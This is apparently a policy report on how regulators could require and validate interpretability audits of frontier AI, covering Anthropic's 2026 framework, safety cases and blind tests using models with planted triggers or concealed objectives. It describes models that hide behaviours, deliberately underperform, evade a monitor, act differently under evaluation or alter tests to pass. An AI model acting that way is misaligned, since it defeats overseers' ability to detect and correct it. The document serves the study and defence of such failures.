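Timing is a bigger difficulty. Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, a government that waited for the technique to mature before writing specific rules would have none during the years that worried him most. Anthropic had the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and Amodei wanted faster research and chip export controls to gain time.

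A similar discussion took place while experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice. In spring 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, encouraged safety researchers to press for interpretability audits. In the comments, its author objected that the third draft did not mention interpretability. A commenter replied that the Code could not require interpretability and probably should not, because the techniques "arent good enough yet" to be mandatory for reducing systemic risks.

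The commenter, Ariel_, describes himself as a mechatronics engineer working on EU AI policy and says one of his projects became the AI Standards Lab. He is very probably Ariel Gil, an engineer who co-founded the Lab and calls it a key contributor to the final Code. Gil also co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which compared the Code's third draft with what AI companies already did. His remark is therefore informed opinion from someone close to the drafting, but not an official statement of the drafters' reasons.

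His reply also gave a legal reason, which was that the draft discussed model evaluations mainly because the AI Act mentions them. Better techniques would remove only the technical obstacle. The post's author then quoted Amodei's proposal but doubted that disclosing interpretability techniques would yet be very useful in a code meant to focus on outcomes. Disclosure is easier to justify in a management-based rule, where a reviewer needs to know what the developer did and why.

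### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

A year later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was progressing so quickly. As one example, it cites the company's own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In an essay with the same title, Amodei described political institutions as very slow to act.

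The full proposal is the Advanced AI Framework, in which Anthropic (2026) would regulate developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify each year that it has done so;
- publish a risk report at least every six months on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research;
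- regularly engage an independent evaluator, who publishes a review of the latest risk report;
- report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days;
- maintain a security programme against theft and insider threats.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It offers several versions of this power, including one in which the agency must go to court.

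The proposal is still mainly management-based. Developers choose their own tests, and no provision sets a detection rate. The large change from Amodei's 2025 essay is in enforcement, since the essay proposed neither compulsory outside evaluation nor a power to block a model.

Neither the summary nor the framework mentions interpretability, so neither includes Amodei's suggestion that companies disclose how they use it. The system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, must summarise testing methods and results, so a developer that used interpretability would presumably report the results there, and one that didn't would have nothing to add. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models, but the framework does not specify whether this includes activations, which the EU's Code at least lists.

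The framework names hardly any techniques for examining a model, so the omission does not show that Anthropic had lost interest in the research. It is still notable, because Anthropic said in July 2026 that the framework fulfilled its earlier goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers.

Anthropic proposes one provision that could still cover interpretability. Under it, public information should let a reader follow most of the reasoning in a risk report and reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information. On a strict reading, a developer that rates the risk of losing control as low because its probes found no sign of deception would have to publish how often those probes miss it. The developer could avoid publishing that rate by basing its conclusion on something else.

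### When specific rules should follow

Anthropic suggests that governments could start with lighter enforcement and reconsider as models and evaluators improve. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) had already set out a similar sequence in *From Principles to Rules*. They contrast broad principles, such as a duty to make advanced AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol. Specific rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles can adapt, but developers may not know what they require, and enforcing them takes more skill.

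A broad principle resembles the general duty in the grid of rules, except that Schuett and colleagues want supervisors to enforce it before any harm occurs. They recommend overseeing developers closely from the start, perhaps with officials permanently based in developers' offices, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They would write some specific rules immediately, such as rules on what information developers must report, and most of the others later.

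They list the assumptions behind this advice and say that anyone who rejects them may prefer more rules:

- Risks from advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
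- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Interpretability does seem to be an immature practice, since analysts often reach different findings about the same model. It is more doubtful that regulators can judge a developer's plan before they know enough to write specific rules. An official needs to know nearly as much to judge whether a probe on three layers is adequate as to write a rule about probes. Judging is easier if the developer has to supply evidence the official can verify, such as a detection rate.

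Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that differing incentives do not clearly favour either approach. A company that can't be trusted to apply a broad principle honestly may also look for ways round a specific rule.

They mention that interpretability could eventually help assess whether people could misuse a model and whether its safeguards work. They advise standards bodies against specifying which practices developers must use, because the best methods for preventing misuse are likely to change. They suggest setting objectives instead, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. A government that follows this advice would move from principles to performance-based rules and might never require a specific technique.

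Schuett and colleagues would move to specific rules as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, but they set no date or threshold. Without one, those rules could take many years to arrive. American nuclear operators faced their last deadline for blind tests 18 years after regulators first drafted the requirement.

A legislature could tie each kind of rule to an observable event. It could require a standard procedure only once independent teams using different reasonable settings usually reach the same finding about the same model, and there is evidence that the finding is correct. Mahale's pass mark would measure the agreement between teams. The legislature could require a detection rate only once some method has reliably found a type of failure in blind tests on several developers' models, and the regulator can run or commission such tests.

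Triggers of this kind give developers a reason to withhold evidence, because developers have much of the relevant evidence and publishing it would bring stricter rules closer. A fixed review date would reduce that incentive. For example, the law could require the regulator, after two years, either to adopt a specific rule for each failure type or to publish its reasons for waiting.

### Safe harbours and safety cases

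A government could offer a safe harbour as a step between requiring plans and making specific methods compulsory. A list of accepted methods would give a small developer a clear way to comply, while a large one would remain free to show that another method is adequate.

The EU's Code of Practice works somewhat like this. *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* describes the Code as the default way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories could expect fewer intrusive audits and possibly lower fines, while other developers would have to prove compliance by other means, such as a detailed gap analysis. The Code offers weaker legal protection than a full safe harbour.

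A safe harbour can also protect developers who keep using an outdated method. If a regulator had listed sparse autoencoders in 2024, developers could have switched to simple probes later but would have had no legal reason to. An expiry date would help, as would requiring the listed method to keep passing the current blind test.

The legislature must also decide what the safe harbour protects a developer from. Anthropic argues that complying with a federal AI law should not by itself provide immunity or a safe harbour from state-law claims. On that view, if a developer used an approved inspection and missed a trigger, people harmed by the model could still sue, even though the developer might have satisfied the federal regulator. The developer would therefore have a reason to look for something better than the approved method. But the list of approved methods would give it less certainty,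 and certainty is much of what attracts companies to safe harbours.

The other intermediate form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators might require one before a developer releases a new frontier system. Unlike a plan, which describes what the developer will do, a safety case has to persuade a reviewer that the result is safe enough. The law doesn't have to specify a technique or a passing score, but the developer bears the burden of proof.

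Suppose that a developer wants to show that a hidden trigger is unlikely to cause serious harm. It might argue that its inspection finds 90% of triggers, that its live monitoring stops 80% of triggers before they do serious harm, and that its staff carried out both as tested. If the two safeguards fail independently, the share of triggers that get past both is

(1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02, or 2%.

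An inspection that would be inadequate alone can thus contribute to a convincing argument. But the reviewer should ask why the safeguards are expected to fail independently. If monitoring misses every trigger that the inspection misses, both miss 10% of triggers, five times the share expected if they fail independently. This could happen if both safeguards relied on similar probes. The developer would also have to show that the 90% figure, measured on planted triggers, applies to real ones.

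A safety case puts this reasoning in writing so a reviewer can challenge it. It also requires more of the regulator than a list of approved methods does. Schuett and colleagues say that regulators need enough expertise to decide whether a safety case demonstrates adequate safety, and should eventually be able to do this without outside help.

### The record of planning rules

Planning rules have produced good results in some other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite Lori Bennear's 2007 study, which linked lower toxic air pollution to state laws requiring firms to plan how they would prevent pollution. They also cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which linked a fall in foodborne illness to a US Food and Drug Administration rule requiring juice producers to carry out the kind of hazard analysis required of meat processors.

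These studies examine real rules and real harms, so they are stronger evidence than a theoretical argument, but they are still a limited basis for AI policy. Researchers have to separate a rule's effect from other influences, because states that adopt planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution, and food may become safer for reasons unrelated to a new rule. An improvement under a planning rule also does not show that a prescriptive or performance-based rule would have done worse.

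The firms also had reasons of their own to plan well. A factory that wastes less of a toxic chemical buys less of it, and a juice company loses customers when its product makes them ill. An AI developer has some similar reasons, since a hidden trigger in its model could ruin its reputation. But a thorough inspection may delay a release while competitors release their models, and a trigger the developer doesn't look for may never be discovered.

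Researchers could judge the pollution and juice rules by counting emissions and illnesses, but nobody can count the concealed objectives in released models. So if AI developers' plans achieved nothing, a regulator might not find out for years.

Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that good results are not guaranteed. Drawing on the National Academies' 2018 report, they say that compliance can slip without continuing oversight and that firms may produce the required analyses and plans only as a formality. They therefore consider some form of audit necessary and would require firms to keep updating their plans so that risk management does not weaken.

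### Paperwork, audits and penalties

Critics of planning rules fear that developers will file vague answers like those in the middle column of the table above. These answers fill the space under each heading but would be hard to prove false. California already encourages such vagueness by penalizing developers who break their published frameworks.

Defenders reply that a legislature can add audits and penalties. Whether these would deter an empty plan depends on how likely auditors are to recognise one. Let *c* be the money a developer saves by filing an empty plan, *q* the chance that an auditor exposes it, and *F* the penalty. If the developer considers only money, filing an empty plan does not pay when

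*qF* > *c*.

If a proper inspection costs $10 million and auditors expose one empty plan in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter empty plans. If they expose half, it must exceed only $20 million. A law with weak audits therefore needs very large penalties, which courts and legislators may be reluctant to impose for bad paperwork.

Anthropic proposes penalties for developers that fail to carry out a required evaluation, publish their framework or report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. The proposed law would also prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. These provisions would apply to a developer that lies or does nothing, but it is unclear whether they would apply to one that honestly publishes a weak plan and follows it.

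The independent evaluator is the main protection against weak plans in that proposal. In a published review, the evaluator would assess the rigour of the risk report and say whether they disagree with its main claims. The agency could act if the evaluator lacked time, access or qualifications, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. But if a poor inspection finds nothing, and the evaluator finds nothing either, the agency might have no grounds to act. The protection therefore depends heavily on who the evaluators are and who pays them.

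An auditor can readily use log files and interviews to check whether a developer did what it promised in its plan. It is harder to check whether the plan was any good. One way is to hold a drill in which the auditor gives the developer's team a few models, some with planted failures. The drill tests whether the team's inspection finds the failures, whether the warning reaches the person named in the plan, and whether that person stops the release.

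A drill can be useful without a pass mark. The regulator could require each developer to take part once a year and publish the detection and false-alarm rates, perhaps without revealing which failures the auditor planted. The public would probably see poor results from a developer with an empty plan, and the regulator would collect the evidence it needs to decide whether a detection rule is feasible.

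## Whether finding planted failures shows that real ones would be found

A drill or a blind test can measure how often a developer's inspectors find failures that an examiner has planted. But a regulator wants to know how often the same inspectors would find failures that nobody planted.

### What observation cannot settle

Health officials face a similar problem when they count cases of a disease. A hundred reported cases might mean 200 infections, half of which came to light, or 1,000 infections, a tenth of which did. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use case counts as one example of a general limit. If two incompatible explanations predict the same observations, those observations can't show which explanation is true. In symbols,

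*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*),

where *o* is everything on record, *z* is the hidden fact, *p*(*o*) is how often each record occurs, and *q*(*z* | *o*) is someone's claim about how likely the hidden fact is, given the record. Whatever *q* a person chooses, summing over all the possible hidden facts gives back the same *p*(*o*), so every choice fits the record perfectly. Collecting more records of the same kind makes *p*(*o*) more precise, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the *q*'s.

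Mukundan and colleagues write about claims that AI systems make about people, such as an employer's inference that an applicant lacks diligence, but their reasoning applies equally to inspections. If inspectors find hidden triggers in 4 of 100 released models, there may be 5 triggers, of which they found 80%, or 40 triggers, of which they found 10%. The regulator sees four detections in both cases, so it can't tell whether the inspection is good or nearly worthless.

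The way out is either a different kind of evidence or an assumption that someone can justify. Software that detects diabetic eye disease has the first. Ophthalmologists can examine the same photographs and say whether the disease is there, so researchers can check the software against their judgement. Nobody can do this for a concealed objective. Planted-failure models can fill the gap only on an assumption:

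*P*(alarm | natural defect) = *P*(alarm | planted defect).

A blind test measures only the right-hand side.

### What audits of planted failures have found

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in which human teams had to work out the concealed objective of a model that had learned to exploit the process that rewarded its answers in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by looking at active features in a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the game. The result doesn't show whether they could have done as well by questioning the model or searching its training data. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, outside access was not enough to identify models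 that deliberately underperformed.

Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. The models rarely admitted the behaviour when asked. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

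With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all worked without examining the target's internals, using a helper model to write many varied inputs and collect the target's responses. The best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%.

The five tools that used the model's internals had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations. On the models that resisted questioning most strongly, where one would most want an internal tool, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

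Interpretability made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But with two of the outside tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the autoencoder displayed features about competitive programming for a model that faked solutions to coding problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The inspection failed even though the tool had supplied a useful clue, which is a good reason to test the tool and its user together, as the nuclear industry does.

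A performance-based rule could not use these success rates as detection rates. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate, and allowing ten guesses is generous. The investigator also could not search the training data, as a developer inspecting its own model could. Half of the models had each learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and for those models a simple text search might have beaten every tool in the experiment. A search would help less with a natural defect, since nobody would know what to search for.

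### When questioning already gives the answer

A tool that examines a model's internals can appear useful even when the inspector could have learned the same thing by asking the model. To account for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on two or three of its ten listed attributes. When prompted, some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

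When the models gave truthful explanations, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that examined the models' internals. When the explanations were missing or false, methods based on gradients, which estimate how much each attribute affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that those tools mostly detected which attributes were in the input, rather than which ones mattered to the decision, as the gradients did.

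They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. The gain in accuracy can be no greater than

√(*I* / 2),

where *I* is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decision beyond what the agent already has from the model's answers and explanations. If questioning has revealed everything relevant, *I* is zero and so is the gain. An examiner who wants to know whether interpretability is worth requiring should therefore run the same test with and without it, and include models whose explanations are false.

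### The same behaviour, planted differently

Researchers usually plant a failure by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on data concentrated on one behaviour. Julian Minder and colleagues found that this leaves traces that are easy to read. Researchers can often expose the planted behaviour by subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's and adding an amplified version of the difference back while the model writes, even about unrelated topics. A defect that developed gradually, along with everything else the model learned, might leave no such trace.

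Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and, with few exceptions, adjusted them until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then trained new models on the outputs of the first models, so that the new models picked up the quirk too.

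One tool they tried was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An AI investigator using it identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the second-hand ones. When the first model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate for its second-hand copies fell to 5.6%. For the same quirks at similar strength, an examiner who planted failures only by direct training would have reported a detection rate two and a half times that of an examiner who used second-hand models.

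The method meant to be most realistic also gave low scores. The researchers altered part of a model's original training data and repeated that stage of training, so the model learned the quirk alongside ordinary material. For essentially every quirk, these models were the hardest or second hardest of the directly trained models for the activation oracle to read. Mixing unrelated material into the narrow training data, which other researchers had recommended, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it clearly lowered the score in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

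Most of the best results also depended on comparing the altered model with the original. An examiner who plants a defect has the original model without it. A developer looking for a natural defect has earlier versions of its model but can't be sure that any of them is free of the defect.

The models had about one billion parameters and trivial quirks, and larger models with dangerous defects may behave differently. The experiment still shows that a detection rate depends partly on how the examiner planted the defects.

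*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) presents evidence that planted failures are not always easier to find than natural ones, so the result of a test on planted failures may not be an upper limit. Planting a failure can damage a model in other ways. Two of the models with the cake-baking quirk showed it equally often, but one got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from the same collection, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In these models, damage seems to have made the planted failure harder to find.

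Wang and colleagues then made models with a bias in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical ability, whereas models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so the loss of ability may not be the cause. But because they run in opposite directions, a regulator can't correct for artificial planting by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score.

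The value of interpretability varied in the same way. All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one, which pushes a model's activations towards honesty, lowered the auditor's average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose by itself. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator pick out unexpected responses. The investigator then edited the prompts and ran them again to find the cause.

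In one example, 26 of 30 responses from the model Gemma 3 misdescribed a short piece of code that generates random numbers. When the investigator renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had misled the model. Edits like this provide a known truth without a planted failure, because the effect of each edit can be measured.

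The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It could read the conversation, and in some runs it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of these tools improved its predictions. They changed the main score for Gemma by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

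Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because the tools had worked in earlier audits of planted failures, and they offer an explanation for the different result here. In a model trained to keep a secret word, the word appears in the activations even though the conversation never mentioned it, so an inspector can flag it as out of place. In the code example, the cause was visible in the prompt. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The plain-language tool identified that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

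This is worrying for anyone who hopes to find hidden triggers, since a trigger is a feature of the input that causes a behaviour. However, the predictor in this experiment already knew about the strange behaviour and only had to explain it, whereas an auditor has to discover it. Most of the behaviours were probably ordinary mistakes with no concealed purpose. The predictor also could not alter the model's activations; doing so would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that tools that succeed on planted failures will also succeed on real ones, but it does not measure how often these tools would miss a natural trigger.

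### Findings from developers' own models

Developers' system cards are the natural place to look for a case in which interpretability revealed a real defect before any other method did. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude among the field's concrete and well-supported uses. Karvonen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, are more cautious about such work. They note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describe using interpretability to look for things the models had not put into words, including suspicion of being tested, thoughts about whoever was grading them, and negative emotions.

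No independent method could confirm these findings, and by this account most of them came with warnings about how far to trust the tools. They may be correct and may have been useful to Anthropic, but a regulator could not count them as successes or misses, so they do not help establish a detection rate for natural defects.

Some published cases of debugging are easier to judge. The plain-language tool's inventors used it to investigate four puzzling behaviours, including a model that replied in Russian to a question in English. The tool pointed to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Nobody had planted this defect, but people had already noticed the strange replies, so the tool helped to explain a known problem.

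Karvonen and colleagues questioned whether the tool was needed even to suggest explanations. They described the four behaviours to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For every behaviour, the tool's answer was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool might still have helped to choose between the guesses, but in these cases its explanations could have been found without it.

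### When nobody agrees what counts as the defect

An examiner who plants a hidden trigger can show that it is there by typing it in. Strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, is harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers cannot yet test a detector properly because they have too few examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

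One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without reasoning about what they believe. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to a user called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without aiming to mislead her. In a less artificial case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications under a scoring system that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been deliberately evading the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit.

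The distinction can completely change a test result. A detector that flags 60 of 100 models labelled deceptive has found every real case if the other 40 have only reflexes, but it has found no real cases if those 40 are the only ones.

Role-play causes similar confusion. One widely used test casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, replied with a lie, but also described the agent's posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A prompt can also alter what a model treats as true. When told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini maintained this claim so firmly that the researchers think its belief may have changed, in which case its false statement was not a lie.

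Even after planting a failure, researchers may be unsure that the model has it. They can train a model on documents that assert a false fact, but they must then check whether the model believes it, using the same uncertain methods as for any other model. Intent to deceive is much easier to establish when a model states it in its written reasoning. But a detector tested only on such cases may just be detecting the written plan, which a person could read without interpretability tools.

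Smith and colleagues do not rule out that a detector which works on simple deception could also work on strategic deception. That would require the two kinds of deception to have something in common inside the model, and the researchers see no way to check this until someone has reliable examples of strategic deception.

### Making the test more like the real thing

One response to the evidence on recipes is to use many of them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend this, including second-hand models as a cheap source of hard cases, and Sheshadri and colleagues agree that nobody knows which recipe produces failures most like future defects. The regulator should then see the result for each recipe separately. If a method finds 95% of failures planted in one way and 40% of those planted in another, an average of 67.5% would hide that it misses most of the second kind.

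The examiner can also check that planting has not damaged the model. Wang and colleagues compare its general knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations with those of the original. They repair some of the damage by blending the two models' weights:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × altered weights.

In one biased medical model, reducing *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while further reductions weakened it. The blend moved the model closer to the original on the other measures. These checks can only show that a planted-failure model resembles a normal one in the respects that researchers measured. Wang and colleagues also warn that researchers could end up optimising for the checks themselves.

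The test could also include natural behaviours. The method of Karvonen and colleagues costs about two dollars per investigation and gives results that anyone with access to the model can verify. But it considers only behaviours that appear in at least 30% of responses to a prompt, and only prompts that someone has tried, so it would miss a trigger that almost nobody types. For deception, Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that act as well as talk. A coding model that alters a test so that its program passes leaves evidence of what it did, whatever it says afterwards, although its motive may remain unclear.

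The examiner can also withhold whole types of failure. Developers will tune their tools to the failures on a published list, so a blind test might include a type not on it. In the AuditBench experiment, the researchers developed their tools using 6 of the 14 behaviours. The overall success rates appear to include all 14, but a regulator could ask for separate results on the other 8.

Evidence on transfer between types is mixed. Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained models to explain their reasoning more faithfully. Karvonen and colleagues report that the gain was 35 percentage points in a test with hints planted in the prompts, but only 2 points on more general questions. In their own experiment, Karvonen and colleagues used a wide range of natural behaviours to train models to predict how edits to their prompts would affect them. These models also improved on the planted hints, and the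 variety in their training may have helped. Neither experiment involved a concealed objective.

### What a regulator could infer from a pass

If a developer's method finds 90% of planted failures in a sound blind test, the regulator knows that the method can detect failures of that kind. To conclude anything about naturally occurring failures, the regulator also has to judge how similar they are to the planted ones.

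Let *s* be the share of natural defects that the inspection would find as readily as the planted ones, and *d* its detection rate in the test. If nothing is known about the remaining natural defects, the inspection might find none of them or all of them. Its detection rate for natural defects then lies between

*sd* and *sd* + (1 − *s*).

| Share of natural defects that resemble the planted ones | Possible detection rate for natural defects, if the test rate is 90% |
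|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% to 92% |
| 50% | 45% to 95% |
| 20% | 18% to 98% |
| 0% | 0% to 100% |

Testing more models with failures planted in the same ways would make the estimate of *d* more precise but would not narrow these ranges. Only evidence about *s* can narrow them, and nobody has a good estimate of *s*.

The estimate should differ between types of failure. A real hidden trigger may also have been planted, by a saboteur who tampered with the training data. In that case, an examiner can make a fairly realistic test by copying the methods of likely saboteurs. It is much less certain that a planted objective resembles a concealed one that developed by accident. A regulator could reasonably give more weight to a pass on triggers than to a pass on objectives, even if the scores were identical.

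Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that does poorly on simple planted rules is unlikely to do well in a real audit. This argument is persuasive when the planted failure is clearly the easier case, but less so if planting it damaged the model and made the failure harder to interpret.

When only a range of possible values is known, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the decision would be justified across the whole range. If half of natural triggers resemble the planted ones, an inspection that finds 45% of natural triggers might still be worth requiring, provided it is not too expensive. But it would be a mistake to relax other safeguards because the inspection finds 90% of planted triggers. In the earlier example of a safety case, inspection and live monitoring together let 2% of triggers through. If inspection actually found 45% and monitoring still stopped 80% of the rest,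 they would let 11% through.

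## What goes wrong when the outcome cannot be measured

Nobody can yet measure how often an inspection misses natural defects in AI models. Regulators of buildings and cars have also written rules about results that they did not observe, and some of those rules failed at great cost. A result can escape measurement for four reasons:

- It is rare. A reactor meltdown, or an AI model helping someone build a weapon, may never happen during a test that a regulator can afford.
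- It appears late. A wall can rot for years before the owner notices, and a model with a concealed objective may behave well until it has a chance to act on it.
- Nobody has defined it precisely. Two inspectors can disagree about whether a wall is "adequately" dry without either being wrong, and Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for "appropriate" transparency.
- The measured party changes it during the test. A car's software can cut emissions in the laboratory, and a model can behave well when it recognises an evaluation.

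Longer testing mainly helps with rare failures, and even there it helps less than one might expect.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose that an examiner gives a model 10,000 prompts and it does nothing harmful. If each prompt independently has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the test leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

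(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, so the model could still fail on 3,000 of its next ten million requests. To lower that limit to one failure in ten million requests, the examiner would need 30 million prompts without a failure, three times the number of requests.

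The true rate may be lower than this limit, and may even be zero. But the rule assumes that the examiner's prompts are a random sample of what users will send. A hidden trigger breaks this assumption. A saboteur would choose a phrase that ordinary prompts don't contain, so ten thousand clean answers provide almost no evidence about whether a trigger exists.

Regulators who can't observe a rare event usually try to predict it. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe had seen this in fire safety, where engineers simulate how a building would burn. These simulations can't cover every scenario, and they depend on assumptions about how people react to an alarm and on somebody's judgement of how hot a burning building may become. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies interpret their models and data in ways that make their own proposals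 look safe. As the analysis gets more complex, fewer people can check it, and the government may accept the company's conclusions too readily. An AI developer's safety case could have the same weakness.

Other participants pointed out that prescriptive rules can hide the same uncertainty, because perhaps nobody knows how much safety the required technology provides. If a rule required a particular probe, the regulator would not have to estimate the failure rate, but the rate would be just as uncertain.

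### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency. Builders could use new methods if an official accepted that they met the code, and private certifiers could compete with local councils to do the checking.

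A later edition of the code's clause on rain, in building.govt.nz's *E2 External Moisture*, requires roofs and outer walls to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage, but it gives no figure for how much dampness is undue. Bennear and Coglianese wrote in The Regulatory Review that the standards covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing. But the official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) treats external moisture as part of the code and reports complaints that its provisions were too vague to administer.

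Officials had only to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that a building complied, and the law didn't require them to inspect it. They relied heavily on manufacturers' statements and on appraisals of individual products, although the leaks had more to do with how builders put the products together. The code's guidance on structural strength was much more detailed, so checking shifted towards structure. Some councils judged their staff by how many permits they issued and how quickly they inspected, and nobody measured whether walls stayed dry.

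From the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular. It had no eaves to shelter the walls, and its smooth cladding often had no gap behind it for water to drain through. Builders also began to use untreated timber. Wind drove rain into the joints, where it stayed and rotted the frame. Hunn and colleagues saw large parts of frames that had rotted within two years of construction.

The damage was inside the walls, so a reliable survey might have required cutting into them. Owners feared for the value of their homes and builders feared lawsuits, so both had reasons to keep the damage secret. Many legal settlements were also confidential. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation*, a later analysis of the reform, also cites weak feedback loops as a cause, in a system that local authorities ran separately.

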